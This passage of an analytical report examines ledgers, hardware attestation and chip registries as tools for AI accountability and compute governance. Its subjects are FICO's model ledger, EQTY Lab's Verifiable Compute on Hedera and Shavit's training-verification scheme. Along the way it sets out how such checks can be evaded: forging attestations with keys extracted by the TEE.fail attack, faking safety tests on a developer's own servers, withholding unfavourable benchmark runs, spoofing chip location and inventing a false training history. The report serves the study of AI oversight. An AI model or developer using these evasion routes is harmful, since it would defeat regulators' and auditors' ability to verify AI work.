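Zoldi's main argument for the ledger is about management, and most of these objections don't weaken it. Before the ledger, managers enforced the development standard through meetings and reviews. Zoldi told Blockworks that the ledger reduces the risk that requirements, tests and approvals "slip through the cracks", and a missing approval now blocks the release. The timing of reviews also matters. Banks had told FICO that 70% to 80% of their AI models never went into use, and Zoldi partly blames reviews held after the work was finished, when the person who should have recorded some detail might have left.

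Zoldi reports that some of the scientists worried about their creativity at first but later accepted the system. According to the Global Finance interview, models now perform better, customers complain less, and staff no longer come in at weekends to fix things. FICO has published no figures for these claims, and Zoldi invented the system and is an executive at FICO, which sells it. Global Finance also gave the system an innovation award, but the magazine's editors choose the winners and do not test the products.

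Even if all the improvements are real, the ledger may not have caused them. The tracking document predates the ledger by about nine years, and it already assigned responsibilities and required tests. In 2019, software began to enforce the document, but any workflow program can block the release of a model that is missing an approval.

A permanent record might still make people more careful. Zoldi says that accountability promotes "the right level of seriousness". That is plausible, and the effect would hold even if the board could secretly rewrite the record, as long as the staff could not. A signed database would presumably have the same effect as the blockchain, and FICO has published no comparison of the two.

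FICO's ledger has a relying party, because the company's release process stops when the record is incomplete. That puts it ahead of proposals whose records nobody consults. But because the relying party is FICO itself, the system is good evidence that a company can govern its staff with a ledger and only weak evidence that outsiders can govern a company that way.

### Two academic designs

The case for a shared ledger is stronger when several organisations build a system together. A chatbot may combine one company's model with another's search tool and a third's data. If it gives a harmful answer, each company has a reason to blame the others, and none has the complete history. *Decentralised Governance for Foundation Model Based Systems* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2023) presents a ledger designed for this situation by researchers at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, and the University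 of New South Wales.

Their design places four registries on a permissioned blockchain, each run by a smart contract:

- The identity registry gives an account to every provider, user, tool and model.
- The procurement registry lists the data, tools and model versions that went into a task. At intervals, it also anchors the system's data stores, so that later tampering would show.
- The response registry stores the model's answers. Appointed verifiers judge them and settle disagreements by vote.
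- The incentive registry tracks who contributed data, tools or checking, so that the system's provider can reward them with tokens.

An investigator could use the procurement registry to see which tools produced a bad answer, and the identity registry to find out who supplied them. Several parties who do not fully trust one another write these records, so the design meets a condition that FICO's does not.

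The provider still keeps a good deal of control. The team that builds the AI system sets up the blockchain, and only appointed verifiers can judge answers. Liu and colleagues also let the provider vote, possibly with a different weight. A harmed user would want to know who chose the verifiers before putting much trust in their verdict. Because the data is anchored only periodically, someone could also alter it and restore it between two anchors without leaving a trace on the chain.

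Liu and colleagues left building a prototype to future work, so the paper has no measurements of cost or speed. Both would matter because the design requires a ledger entry for every answer.

Lohachab and Urovi (2024) of Maastricht University built a system for tracking model cards, the short documents in which developers describe a model's purpose, performance and limits. Developers can edit these cards at any time, so a user who relied on one version may later find another in its place. The system, described in *A Blockchain-Based Approach for Model Card Accountability and Regulatory Compliance*, uses smart contracts to track each card from creation to withdrawal and gives different roles different rights to see or change it. Users sign in through accounts that are themselves programs (called account abstraction), which allows more flexible rules than a single secret key.

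They report that their proof of concept kept an unalterable record of each version of a model card. Such a record would show if a developer deleted a warning, but not if the developer left it out from the start. Hugging Face already stores model cards in Git repositories with a history of changes. A blockchain would add protection against the site or a developer rewriting that history, as would the witnessed logs described in the first section.

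### How many designs went beyond a prototype

Two literature reviews from 2026 found very few blockchain systems for AI in production use. *SoK* (Kathia, Tasca and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 53 peer-reviewed studies published between 2020 and 2025 that combine AI with blockchains or similar ledgers. In 27 of them, the ledger supported the AI system. None of the 27 reported use at production scale, and only one, a decentralised training system called AIArena, had run on a public test network. Roughly a third recorded where data came from, how developers processed it, or what a model produced, and these are the most similar to FICO's system.

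The 27 studies all had at least a prototype, so the count leaves out designs that stayed on paper. It also leaves out companies such as FICO that use a ledger without publishing a peer-reviewed study about it, so the lack of studies reporting production use doesn't mean that nobody uses such a system. More importantly, the studies seldom measured how the ledger affected the AI system's overall performance. Kathia and colleagues conclude that the ledger's effect on users' trust in real use is poorly understood, although 37% of the studies gave trust as an aim.

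In *Infusion of Blockchain to Establish Trustworthiness in AI Supported Software Evolution*, Naserameri and Rilling (2026) reviewed a narrower field, the use of blockchains to make AI programming tools more trustworthy. They started with 603 papers, kept 44, and added 52 by following citations. Only six recent studies applied blockchains to AI-assisted programming tasks. They also found little real-world testing and noted that the studies define trust inconsistently. Claims that two systems increase trust may therefore rest on different measures.

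### Why a training record does not vouch for the model

Allen and colleagues raise a more basic objection that better testing would not remove. In their survey's chapter on misconceptions, they dispute the claim that a model becomes trustworthy once its developer records its training data and answers on a blockchain, which they trace to a widely cited IBM blog post.

Listing datasets on a blockchain does not prove that the developer trained the model on them, and even a correct list does not show how the model will behave. Allen and colleagues add that proving which model gave an answer would not make the answer trustworthy, because knowing which model is running is little evidence that it meets its users' expectations.

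Developers can partly prove which data they used. A trusted execution environment can sign a statement that a program fetched data from a particular source and trained a model on it. Allen and colleagues say that this can add substantial overhead, especially when training large neural networks. Even a perfect statement of this kind would not prove how the model behaves.

Allen and colleagues also doubt that openness does much good without a plan for using it. For example, a writer who wants to check whether a developer used her books would need the list of training data, a way to show that she owns the text, and a remedy, such as a method for removing the books' influence from a finished model. Each of these may be harder to build than the record. They ask developers to show through case studies what transparency changes for users.

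The objection is weaker for FICO's models than for a large language model. FICO uses small networks built to be readable, in which each latent feature combines no more than two inputs, so a reviewer can examine every relationship. The ledger also covers tests, not just data. But the entry for a bias test is still a statement that a scientist ran it and colleagues accepted the result. An auditor who wants more than that statement would have to run the test again. The ledger could help by identifying which code, data and model the team used, if FICO has kept all three.

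### Record-keeping under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires much of what FICO records. It classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, but excludes those that detect fraud. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must prepare technical documentation that covers the main design choices, the origin of the training data, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. The provider must keep this documentation for ten years. The system must automatically log events while it runs, and the provider must keep any logs it controls for at least six months.

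A folder of signed reports can satisfy the Act's documentation rule, since the Act does not require a blockchain or any other technology that makes records impossible to alter. FICO's ledger would be a convenient source for those reports, but it would not replace the operating logs, which record individual events after the sale.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, took effect on July 27 and postponed them. According to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026), by the law firm White & Case, they now begin on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems, which include credit scoring. For high-risk AI built into products, the date is August 2, 2028, according to the leasing industry's association, Leaseurope (2026).

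### Qualified electronic ledgers

A separate EU law, the eIDAS regulation on electronic signatures and similar services, gives some ledgers a special status in court. Its 2024 revision defines an electronic ledger as a sequence of electronic records that ensures their integrity and the accuracy of their order in time. That definition covers a blockchain, but it could also cover a well-kept log with one operator.

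A court may not reject a ledger as evidence merely because it is electronic or unqualified. If the ledger is qualified, the court presumes that its records are intact and in the right order unless someone proves otherwise. To qualify, a ledger must identify where each record came from, keep the records in a unique chronological sequence, and make any later change immediately detectable. One or more qualified trust service providers must also create and manage it. These are companies that a national authority has approved and continues to supervise.

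The last condition puts the law closer to the trusted registry than to the public blockchain. Nobody manages Ethereum in that sense, so its records do not get the presumption. Records in a ledger that a model developer runs for itself do not get it either, unless the developer becomes a qualified provider. The presumption covers only the integrity and order of records, not whether a bias report in the ledger is accurate.

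The original regulation already offered a simpler option for a developer who only wants to prove that a document existed by a certain date. A qualified provider can timestamp the document's hash, and courts then presume that the date is accurate and the document unchanged. FICO could have the latest hash of its ledger timestamped every day.

### Personal data that nobody can erase

Records of how a model was built contain personal data, such as the scientists' names. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to erase personal data once they no longer need it, which conflicts with a record designed to last forever. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, published draft guidance on this conflict in April 2025 and adopted the final version on July 7, 2026. The law firm Slaughter and May found very few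 changes between the two.

The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) do not accept technical impossibility as an excuse for failing to erase personal data. An organisation must plan for deletion before it starts, and if it doesn't, it may have to delete the whole chain. It must also document why it needs a blockchain and what the alternatives were. Parts of the guidelines do not cover a chain that a single entity runs for itself, as FICO appears to, but the entity must still justify its choice if the chain holds personal data.

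The board advises organisations to keep personal data off the chain and, if they need a link to it, to store only a proof that the data exists. An ordinary hash is usually not enough on a public chain. A phone number, for example, has so few possible values that someone could hash them all and look for a match. The board therefore recommends mixing in a secret key or a long random value before hashing. The hash still counts as personal data while the organisation holds that secret. Once the organisation deletes the secret, nobody should be able to connect the hash to a person, unless the secret has leaked or someone has broken the hash function.

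A developer could use this method to anchor a training set that contains personal data. It suits FICO's ledger less well, because the ledger is meant to show who approved what. Deleting the secret would leave a record that somebody approved variable #51817, with no way to find out who. A European company that copied the design would have to keep the names readable for as long as it needed them, for example for the ten years set by the AI Act, and then delete the link.

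The board also advises organisations to prefer permissioned ledgers, since it is easier to identify who is responsible for the data on them. The EDPB (2026) kept that advice after objections in its public consultation. It also rejected the complaint that the guidelines ban public blockchains, saying this was unrelated to their substance. Organisations can still use public chains where the purpose requires public access, but an organisation that writes readable personal data to one needs a reason to keep that data public for the life of the chain.

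FICO's control over its ledger makes deletion easier. According to the London Blockchain Conference's report, each model has its own chain, so the company can delete one when it retires the model and no longer has to keep the records. This is possible because no outsider holds a copy, but for the same reason an outsider cannot be sure that the record is complete. If FICO gave each bank only a hash, as suggested above, it could still delete the names, and the banks could detect any rewriting of the chain for as long as FICO kept it.

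## Certifying AI computation on Hedera: EQTY Lab's Verifiable Compute

When FICO's ledger records that a model passed its bias test, readers have to trust the people who signed the entry. EQTY Lab, a Los Angeles start-up founded in 2022, uses evidence signed by computer chips instead. Its product, Verifiable Compute, runs AI work inside protected areas of Intel and NVIDIA chips, collects their signed statements about what ran there, and timestamps the statements on Hedera, a public ledger run by a council of large organisations.

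### How hardware attestation works

Whoever controls an ordinary computer can read and change any program on it. A hospital that uses a medical model on somebody else's servers never receives the model file, so it can't check the file's hash, and the operator could secretly substitute a cheaper model. A trusted execution environment is meant to make such a substitution detectable.

The processor first isolates the program. Intel's server technology, Trust Domain Extensions (TDX), protects a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system. The processor encrypts the virtual machine's memory and blocks access from other software, including the cloud company's control software. NVIDIA's H100 and later AI chips (GPUs) have a similar protected mode.

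The processor also hashes the code that starts the virtual machine and keeps the result in a register that software cannot overwrite. When the virtual machine loads another component and reports its hash, the processor hashes that together with another register's current value and stores the result. The final values depend on every reported component and the order in which they loaded.

In the last step, attestation, the hospital sends a random number to the virtual machine. The processor puts the number in a report with the measurements and its firmware version, and protected software on the chip signs the report with a secret key. The random number shows that the report is fresh, and a certificate from Intel shows that the key belongs to a genuine Intel chip. The GPU has its own key and a certificate from NVIDIA, so the hospital also needs a report from the GPU. Intel describes a joint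 service with NVIDIA that checks both reports together.

The hospital still has to know which software produces the measurements it receives. Either the publisher releases the code with build instructions exact enough to reproduce the same hash, or the hospital has to trust the publisher's claim.

The hospital must also trust Intel and NVIDIA. If either company certified a key that belonged to no real chip, nobody could tell from the attestation. Many cryptocurrency developers accept this dependence, although their field aims to avoid having to trust companies. Allen and colleagues report that infrastructure using trusted computing builds nearly half of Ethereum's blocks.

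### The machine's owner can attack it

Some attacks on trusted execution environments use side channels, in which another program on the same computer infers secrets from timing or memory use. Chip makers respond to these with firmware updates, but physical attacks are harder to fix. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published a physical attack called TEE.fail. They put a device costing less than $1,000 between a server's memory and its processor and recorded the encrypted traffic. TDX always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way, and the repeated patterns let the researchers work out a secret signing key. With it they could forge attestations that passed as genuine and present GPU work as protected when it was not. Intel does not count such attacks among those TDX is meant to stop.

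This matters more for accountability than for privacy. Chip makers designed these protections for customers worried about the cloud company's staff or its other customers. Cloud companies guard their buildings and have little reason to attack their own servers. But an AI developer that wants to fake a safety test on its own servers has the access and the motive to attack them. The attestation is stronger evidence if the developer rents the servers, because the developer would then need the cloud company's help to cheat.

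### One benchmark, from the chip to the ledger

Tina Morrison joined EQTY Lab after 17 years in the US federal government, where she regulated health technology. Her talk, *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains*, demonstrates the product on MindEye 2, a model that reconstructs the pictures people have seen from scans of their brains. Such a test would go through roughly these steps:

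1. The cloud company starts a protected virtual machine with a GPU attached. Both chips produce attestations.
2. EQTY Lab's software, running inside the virtual machine, hashes the model, the test data and the code.
3. The test runs, and the software hashes the score.
4. The software combines the attestations and hashes into a manifest, a structured text file that describes the whole job.
5. It anchors the manifest on Hedera, which returns a time and a position in the sequence of messages.
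6. An auditor checks the chip makers' signatures and compares the manifest with the record on Hedera.

The hashes link one job to the next. If the training manifest lists a hash for the finished model, the test manifest should list the same hash as its input. A developer who trained one model and tested another would leave a visible mismatch. The manifest contains no scans or model weights, so an auditor can check the record without seeing patients' data or repeating the work.

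Morrison says that ordinary attestation proves which environment ran, and that Verifiable Compute adds proof of governance, correctness and computation. The chips support this added proof only indirectly, by attesting that EQTY Lab's software, which hashes the data and the model, was running. An auditor therefore has to read the software's code, or rely on someone who has, to check that it hashes the right things.

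Some entries in the record may have no support from the chips. Morrison's demonstration showed that the work took place in North Carolina, but a standard attestation identifies a chip without showing where it is, so the location presumably came from the cloud company. This weakens one of the product's selling points, because EQTY Lab's partners market it to governments that want proof that their data stayed inside their borders.

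A valid manifest also does not show whether the test was any good. The chips would sign the result even if the test data was too easy or had leaked into the training data.

### The 400,000x claim

Morrison puts the cost at 10% of the computing bill. Hedera's *The backbone of the AI economy* (2026), a marketing book, says the chips generate attestations with "near-zero overhead". The two estimates may cover different things, since producing an attestation is only part of running a job in protected mode.

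EQTY Lab (2025) gave a much larger number in its July 2025 press release announcing that the product was running on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, promising "over 400,000x performance boosts compared to conventional methods" without specifying the methods. Hedera's case study *Bringing trust to AI on next generation hardware from NVIDIA and Intel* (2025) changes the comparison to "conventional cryptographic methods". Neither document specifies a model, a task or a measured time.

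The 400,000 figure probably compares hardware attestation with cryptographic proofs of computation, which need no special chips but take far more work to produce. It can't mean that AI runs 400,000 times faster, since the protection slows it down. The proofs now take much less computation than they used to. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives an overhead of 70 to 95 times for Anthropic's system. By comparison, hardware with a 10% overhead would need roughly 60 to 90 times less computation. That is still a large advantage, but it requires the buyer to trust the chip makers.

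### What Hedera adds

Hedera's consensus service organises messages into public channels called topics. Anyone can read a topic, and anyone who knows its number can post to it unless its creator restricts posting. Hedera puts the price at under $0.001 a message, so a million manifests would cost less than $1,000. The network agrees on the order of the messages and gives each one a timestamp. A running hash links each message to the ones before it.

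The chips' signatures would be just as valid without Hedera, and EQTY Lab did not mention Hedera when it announced the product in December 2024. The ledger adds a time and an order that neither EQTY Lab nor its client can change later, and the client could still prove the date if EQTY Lab went out of business. To do so, the client would need to keep the manifest, because the fingerprint on the ledger is useless without the file. It should also keep a copy of the message, since Hedera stores messages outside the main network.

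Hedera (2024) gives the most specific use for the timestamp, which is to show whether an attestation predates the discovery of a security flaw. For example, after TEE.fail was published in October 2025, an auditor might suspect that someone had used a stolen key to forge an old attestation. If the attestation was on Hedera by December 2024, the forger would have needed the technique ten months before its publication, which is possible but much less likely.

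The timestamp shows only that an attestation existed by a certain date, so it does not support Hedera's claim that it also helps verifiers trust attestations made after a patch. A company could post an old attestation after the patch came out. The firmware version in the attestation is better evidence that the chip had the patch. To prove that a job ran after a certain date, the software would have to include something nobody could have known earlier, such as the hash of a recent Hedera message.

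The ledger also does not show what a company leaves out. A developer could run a benchmark ten times and post only the best result. Hedera numbers the messages in a topic, so an auditor would notice if the developer withheld one that it had posted, but a run that was never posted leaves no gap in the numbering.

### Timestamping authorities and logs

A conventional timestamping authority does most of the same job. Under an IETF standard from 2001, the client sends the authority only a file's hash. The authority adds the time and a serial number, signs the result and returns it as a token. Anyone with the authority's public key can check the token offline. Some authorities offer the service free.

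The main weakness is that the authority, or a thief who steals its key, can sign any date. Clients can reduce the risk by getting tokens from several authorities in different countries. In 1991, long before Bitcoin, Stuart Haber and Scott Stornetta proposed linking each timestamp to earlier ones by hashes, so that nobody could insert a backdated entry. Their company, Surety, later printed a hash of its records every week in the *New York Times*, where nobody could change it.

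A witnessed transparency log would establish both the order and the date of entries. Apple combines a log with hardware attestation in Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles AI requests too large for an iPhone. Apple publishes the measurements of the server software in an append-only log. The phone, as the relying party, checks the log every time and sends data to a server only if the server's attested software is listed there. The design uses no blockchain, but users depend on Apple for both the chips and the log.

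The EU's AI Act contains no test that rules out centralised audit trails, although Hedera argues in its marketing book that the Act requires audit trails that centralised systems "cannot credibly deliver". Hedera has an advantage over a single timestamping authority because no one key can forge a date. But a company that only wants to date its own records would gain little by using Hedera instead of three timestamping authorities or a witnessed log.

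### Who runs Hedera

Anyone can write to Hedera, but only members of its governing body, the Hedera Council, may run the computers that maintain it, so in that respect it is a permissioned ledger. The council has 31 members from 11 industries, and its members have included Deutsche Telekom, Boeing and the London School of Economics. Members serve up to two consecutive three-year terms, except Swirlds, the company founded by Hedera's inventors, which has a permanent seat. Swirlds's subsidiary Hashgraph does much of the technical work under contract. According to the council, each member has one vote, and members approve software updates and prices.

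This arrangement is far more independent than FICO's ledger. EQTY Lab controls none of the computers that maintain the record, and rewriting it would take collusion among many well-known organisations with reputations to lose. Outsiders can keep their own copies of the messages, so they could also detect changes to old entries.

The Council's members can still act together, and are sometimes meant to. Each computer's weight in reaching agreement depends on the tokens staked to it, and the Council decides where to stake the tokens in its own treasury. In March 2023, an attacker stole tokens through a flaw in Hedera's smart contract code, and Hedera's managers shut off public access to the network until the Council had approved a fix. That protected users, but it also showed that Hedera's operators can keep everyone from posting. A company dating its safety tests could tolerate a short outage,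 but a critic would have more reason to worry if a Council member wanted to block their record.

The organisations promoting Verifiable Compute also have ties to the ledger. On May 5, 2026, the Hedera Council's members approved the membership of Accenture, the consulting firm developing the product for governments, according to the Council's *Meeting Minutes*. One vote among more than thirty would give Accenture little power over the record, but a government that bought the system from Accenture would be relying on a ledger that its supplier helps to run. Hedera Foundation, another partner in the government project, received 3.5 billion of the network's tokens from the Council in February 2025.

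### The argument from regulation

Morrison's case for the product comes from her previous job. Companies sent her agency test reports as PDFs, many of them containing screenshots. Reviewers could not tell whether a company had run the reported tests, and had to rely on what she calls social trust. A manifest signed by the chips would be much harder to fake than a screenshot, and a computer could check thousands of manifests.

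This is a strong argument for attestation, but it would be just as strong if the company attached a conventional timestamp. It also depends on a regulator that accepts manifests and knows how to check them, and Morrison does not name one.

Companies can also use the product internally. According to EQTY Lab (2024), a "verifiable governance gate" can halt an AI system when a required control is missing. FICO's release process works similarly, and neither needs an outside ledger to do this.

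### Who uses it

The evidence of use consists almost entirely of announcements by EQTY Lab and its partners, which give conflicting launch dates. In December 2024, EQTY Lab said it had delivered Verifiable Compute that month to its first clients, in the life sciences, government, finance and media, but did not name them. A Hedera post published the same day ended by placing the launch in the first quarter of 2025. Hedera's November 2025 case study repeats that ending almost word for word but moves the launch to 2026, although its opening line says that EQTY Lab "has launched" the product. The first clients may have received an early version, and the later date may be a delay or careless editing.

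The July 2025 release describes the Blackwell system as a "reference implementation", meaning a working example for others to copy. It names SCAN, a British cloud company, as the host and quotes its chief executive as saying that customers can now use the technology. It also says that Accenture's Brussels laboratory "will be testing and deploying" the product. Nine months later, Hedera's marketing book still described the laboratory's work as upcoming and the first public-sector pilots as planned.

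In between, the partners launched a related product for governing AI agents. Derrick reported the launch in *EQTY Lab launches verifiable AI governance solution on Hedera* without naming a customer. Hedera (2025) says the partners showed the system at an NVIDIA conference in Washington, with a tabletop exercise that trains officials to respond to emergencies and cyberattacks.

Published sources name a few outside organisations that have used EQTY Lab's tools or worked with the company. Hedera's *EQTY Lab Brings Open Source AI Integrity Framework to Hugging Face Community* (2024) describes ClimateGPT, a set of climate models from the company Erasmus.AI that used EQTY Lab's tools and Hedera in January 2024, eleven months before the hardware product came out. NSFOCUS's *RSAC 2025 Innovation Sandbox*, a profile by a security company, lists three collaborators. Hala Systems worked with EQTY Lab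 to support European prosecutors in cases related to Ukraine, Living Content used a different EQTY Lab product to credit artists, and Princeton University took part in brain research. The profile gives neither the number of records each produced nor who checked them, so these are leads rather than proof of regular use.

Nobody appears to have published an independent audit of EQTY Lab's own software, which does the hashing that the manifest depends on. The existing audits cover other technology. The Council points to a review of Hedera's consensus algorithm by the company FP Complete and a formal proof from Carnegie Mellon University. *Challenging the Boundaries of CC*, a report by the security firm CENSUS, examines Intel and NVIDIA's protected modes working together on Google's cloud. Intel vice-president Anand Pashupathy endorsed the product in *Verifiable Compute*, writing that it "could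 play a transformative role", but Intel also sells the processors.

Message counts would be better evidence of use than any of these announcements. Genfinity (2026), a cryptocurrency news site, reports that Hedera had processed more than 71 billion transactions by spring 2026 and was handling about 164 million a day. Those totals cover every use of the network, and neither EQTY Lab nor Hedera has said how many came from Verifiable Compute. Hedera topics are public, so if EQTY Lab published the ID numbers of the topics it uses, anyone could count the messages.

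## Tracking AI chips and pausing computation: chip registries and Buterin's proposal

A developer using EQTY Lab's Verifiable Compute chooses which jobs to record on the ledger, so it can leave out any run it wants to hide. Catching hidden runs requires accounting for what chips did even if their owners don't cooperate, which starts with knowing who owns them. Researchers have proposed official registries of AI chips for this purpose. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, has gone further and proposed a way to switch off most of the world's AI chips in an emergency.

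Governments have their own reasons to want such a list. The United States restricts exports of its most advanced AI chips to China and needs to know whether buyers elsewhere pass them on. Regulators also care about large training runs, since these may produce the most dangerous models. The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. But Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical way to check them. The lack of checks would be a bigger problem for two rival governments that agreed to limit training, because each would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

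Chips are easier to track than data or algorithms because nobody can copy a chip and send it over the internet, and a handful of companies control production, as O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. Chip tracking assumes, though, that dangerous models will keep needing many specialised chips in a few places. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion weights on computers spread across continents, over ordinary internet connections. It is unclear whether that method can keep up with the leading models. If it can, a list of large data centres will miss much of the training that matters.

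### What a chip registry records

In a typical design, the manufacturer gives each chip a unique serial number and enters it in the registry with the first buyer's name. When the chip changes hands, the seller and the buyer report the transfer. Owners also report chips that break. Inspectors visit data centres and compare the serial numbers they find with the registry.

Registering new chips would be fairly easy. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studied a possible US registry before the 2024 election, noted that Nvidia and AMD held more than 95% of the market, so the government would need to deal with only two or three companies. Tracking transfers would be harder. US law already requires American organisations to report some transfers of military technology, but it has no precedent for requiring reports of sales between foreign companies. Convergence Analysis expected substantial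 objections from US allies to such a requirement.

The registry also has to start with a complete count of chips. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, suggests counting them at the factories, because fewer than two dozen plants worldwide could make sufficiently advanced chips at the time. Each company that handled the silicon before the final buyer would have to account for it, and the last holder would be responsible for any that went missing.

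In an invented example, a registry lists 100,000 chips, and every entry is correct when the chips leave the factory. The owners then smuggle 1,000 of them abroad without reporting it, so the registry still lists those chips with their lawful owners. If the registry were on Ethereum, anyone could confirm that nobody had altered the 1,000 entries, but the blockchain would not detect that the chips had moved, which is the oracle problem again.

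Random inspections can reveal missing chips, which the list alone cannot. With 1% of the listed chips missing, inspectors who ask to see 230 chips at random have a 1 − 0.99^230, or about 90%, chance of finding that at least one is missing, after checking less than a quarter of one percent of the chips. The same 230 checks would have only about a 2% chance of exposing the theft of ten chips. Random inspection is therefore effective against organised smuggling but does little to detect pilfering.

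A shared ledger protects against a dishonest registrar. A bribed official could change a smuggled chip's entry to say that its owner had scrapped it last year, but an add-only record with outside copies would expose the change. Rival governments might also refuse to rely on a database that one of them controls. A transparency log with witnesses in several countries would address both problems. It would also be easier to keep partly confidential than a public blockchain, and companies and armies may not want to reveal how many chips they have.

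*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) is a plan for halting dangerous training runs. It includes a worldwide chip registry audited by an international body, and it suggests that the audits could use "digital tools such as blockchain-based chip serialization" to track chips across borders. It proposes no other use of blockchain. Inspectors would still compare the registry with factory, customs and purchase records, and a centralised database would hold each chip's ownership history.

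### Smuggling and the Chip Security Act

Experts disagree about how many chips smugglers divert. O'Gara and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Fist and Grunewald as evidence of large-scale diversion to countries under US export controls. Ansari quotes the researcher Belfield, who says most assessments find the diversion "relatively small and insignificant". A random sample of the kind just described would answer the question better than either judgement, but inspectors would first need a list of chips to sample from.

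The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would go part of the way toward tracking AI chips. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version in March 2026. Its main provision, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year from the law's passage to require a "chip security mechanism" on exported advanced chips, so that officials can tell whether someone has diverted them. The duty applies only "to the maximum extent practicable".

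According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays reporting by *MIT Technology Review*, the bill's tracking mechanism could be inspections of facilities, statements by companies, or signals from the chips themselves. Any of these would satisfy the bill, and the Commerce Department would choose, so the bill does not require a blockchain. The department would rely on the information itself, and it can punish exporters.

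Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the bill calls for "periodic" audits but does not require random ones. An owner who knows the date can move incriminating equipment out before the inspectors arrive. This is a serious weakness if the owner is hiding extra chips, but it matters less if chips are missing, because advance notice does not help the owner produce a chip with a particular serial number that is now in another country.

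Signals from the chips, or pings, are the strictest option. A server sends the chip a random number to sign, as in attestation, and times the reply. Nothing travels faster than light, so if the reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A slow connection can make a chip seem farther away than it is but never closer. Ansari cites an estimate by the researchers Brass and Aarne that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years.

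The ping is reliable only if the chip's key stays secret. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that someone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location, for example by answering pings from a computer in a permitted country. The TEE.fail researchers extracted a similar key from an Intel processor.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Foster wants the bill to pass and has nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But his account fits Brass and Aarne's estimate and an existing Nvidia product. Newsroom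 America's *Media Monitor* (2026) describes Fleet Intelligence, a tool Nvidia announced in December 2025 that lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia would not say whether the tool could prevent smuggling.

The Chip Security Act's best chance of becoming law is as part of the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. In July 2026 lawmakers moved to attach three export-control measures to the defence bill, and China's government denounced them (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed a group of chip bills for the package (Political Wire, 2026, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*). Faisal (2026) writes in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip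 Sales to China* that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the three measures needed, and that Congress could publish the text within days. The Chip Security Act is probably one of the three, since Newsroom America listed it in November among three chip bills under consideration. It was not yet law on December 4.

### Checking what the chips did

Even a perfect registry would show only where the chips are. A government that wanted to limit dangerous training would also need to know what ran on them. Shavit's scheme is the most detailed answer to that problem, and it works as follows:

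1. At random moments, a chip's firmware (its built-in low-level software) pauses the chip and copies the part of the model's weights in its memory to the owner's storage. It hashes this copy, called a snapshot. The chip keeps the hash where only the firmware can write, or signs it and sends it to a central server that the inspectors trust.
2. The developer keeps a training history for each model, consisting of the data in the order it was used, the settings, and full copies of the weights from various points in the run. The inspectors get hashes of this history.
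3. The inspectors choose chips at random from the registry. They check each chip's serial number, look for signs of tampering, and read the stored hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer must produce the training history that led to that snapshot.
5. Both sides load the history into a trusted cluster, a small set of computers that they both trust and that has no connection to the outside world. The cluster reruns short stretches of the training and checks that the results come close to the saved weights. They will not match exactly because of small hardware variations.
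6. Programs on the cluster then check the history against the agreed rules, such as a limit on total computation or a ban on certain training data.

The inspectors never see the data or the weights. A secret run would leave hashes on the chips that the developer could not explain without revealing the run. The snapshots come at random times so the developer cannot swap in harmless weights just before a snapshot.

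Inspectors need to check only a small share of a company's chips, because a large run occupies many of them. Suppose the limit is 10^25 operations and a company owns 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Snapshots from before the limit can't prove a violation, since the developer might have stopped there, so Shavit's calculation covers runs that reach at least twice the limit. The second half of such a run takes about 115,000 chip-days, or roughly 3,800 chips for 30 days. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, 95% of those chips will hold at least one incriminating hash by the end of the month. They make up about 3.6% of the company's chips, so 63 random checks have a 90% chance of finding one. Shavit puts the total at 771 checks a year.

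The number of checks needed rises quickly as the runs get smaller. To catch a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, inspectors would have to check about 24,300 of the 100,000 chips each year. Shavit also calculated that monitoring 10 million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, for runs above 10^25 operations would take 232,000 checks a year, or 232 inspectors checking 1,000 chips each. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

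The training history is the weakest step. Nobody has proved that a developer could not invent a false history that ends in the same weights, and Shavit leaves this as an open problem. One partial defence is to make the chip store a hash of the settings and the data order when the run begins, before the developer can know what the snapshots will contain. Shavit did not see how to extend this to training in which the data is generated during the run, such as learning by trial and error.

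The scheme's firmware cannot tell AI training from other heavy computation such as climate modelling, so the owners would have to exempt some chips. Many chips already in use lack the necessary security features. Owners could also tamper with a chip, although Shavit expects most physical attacks to leave damage an inspector would notice.

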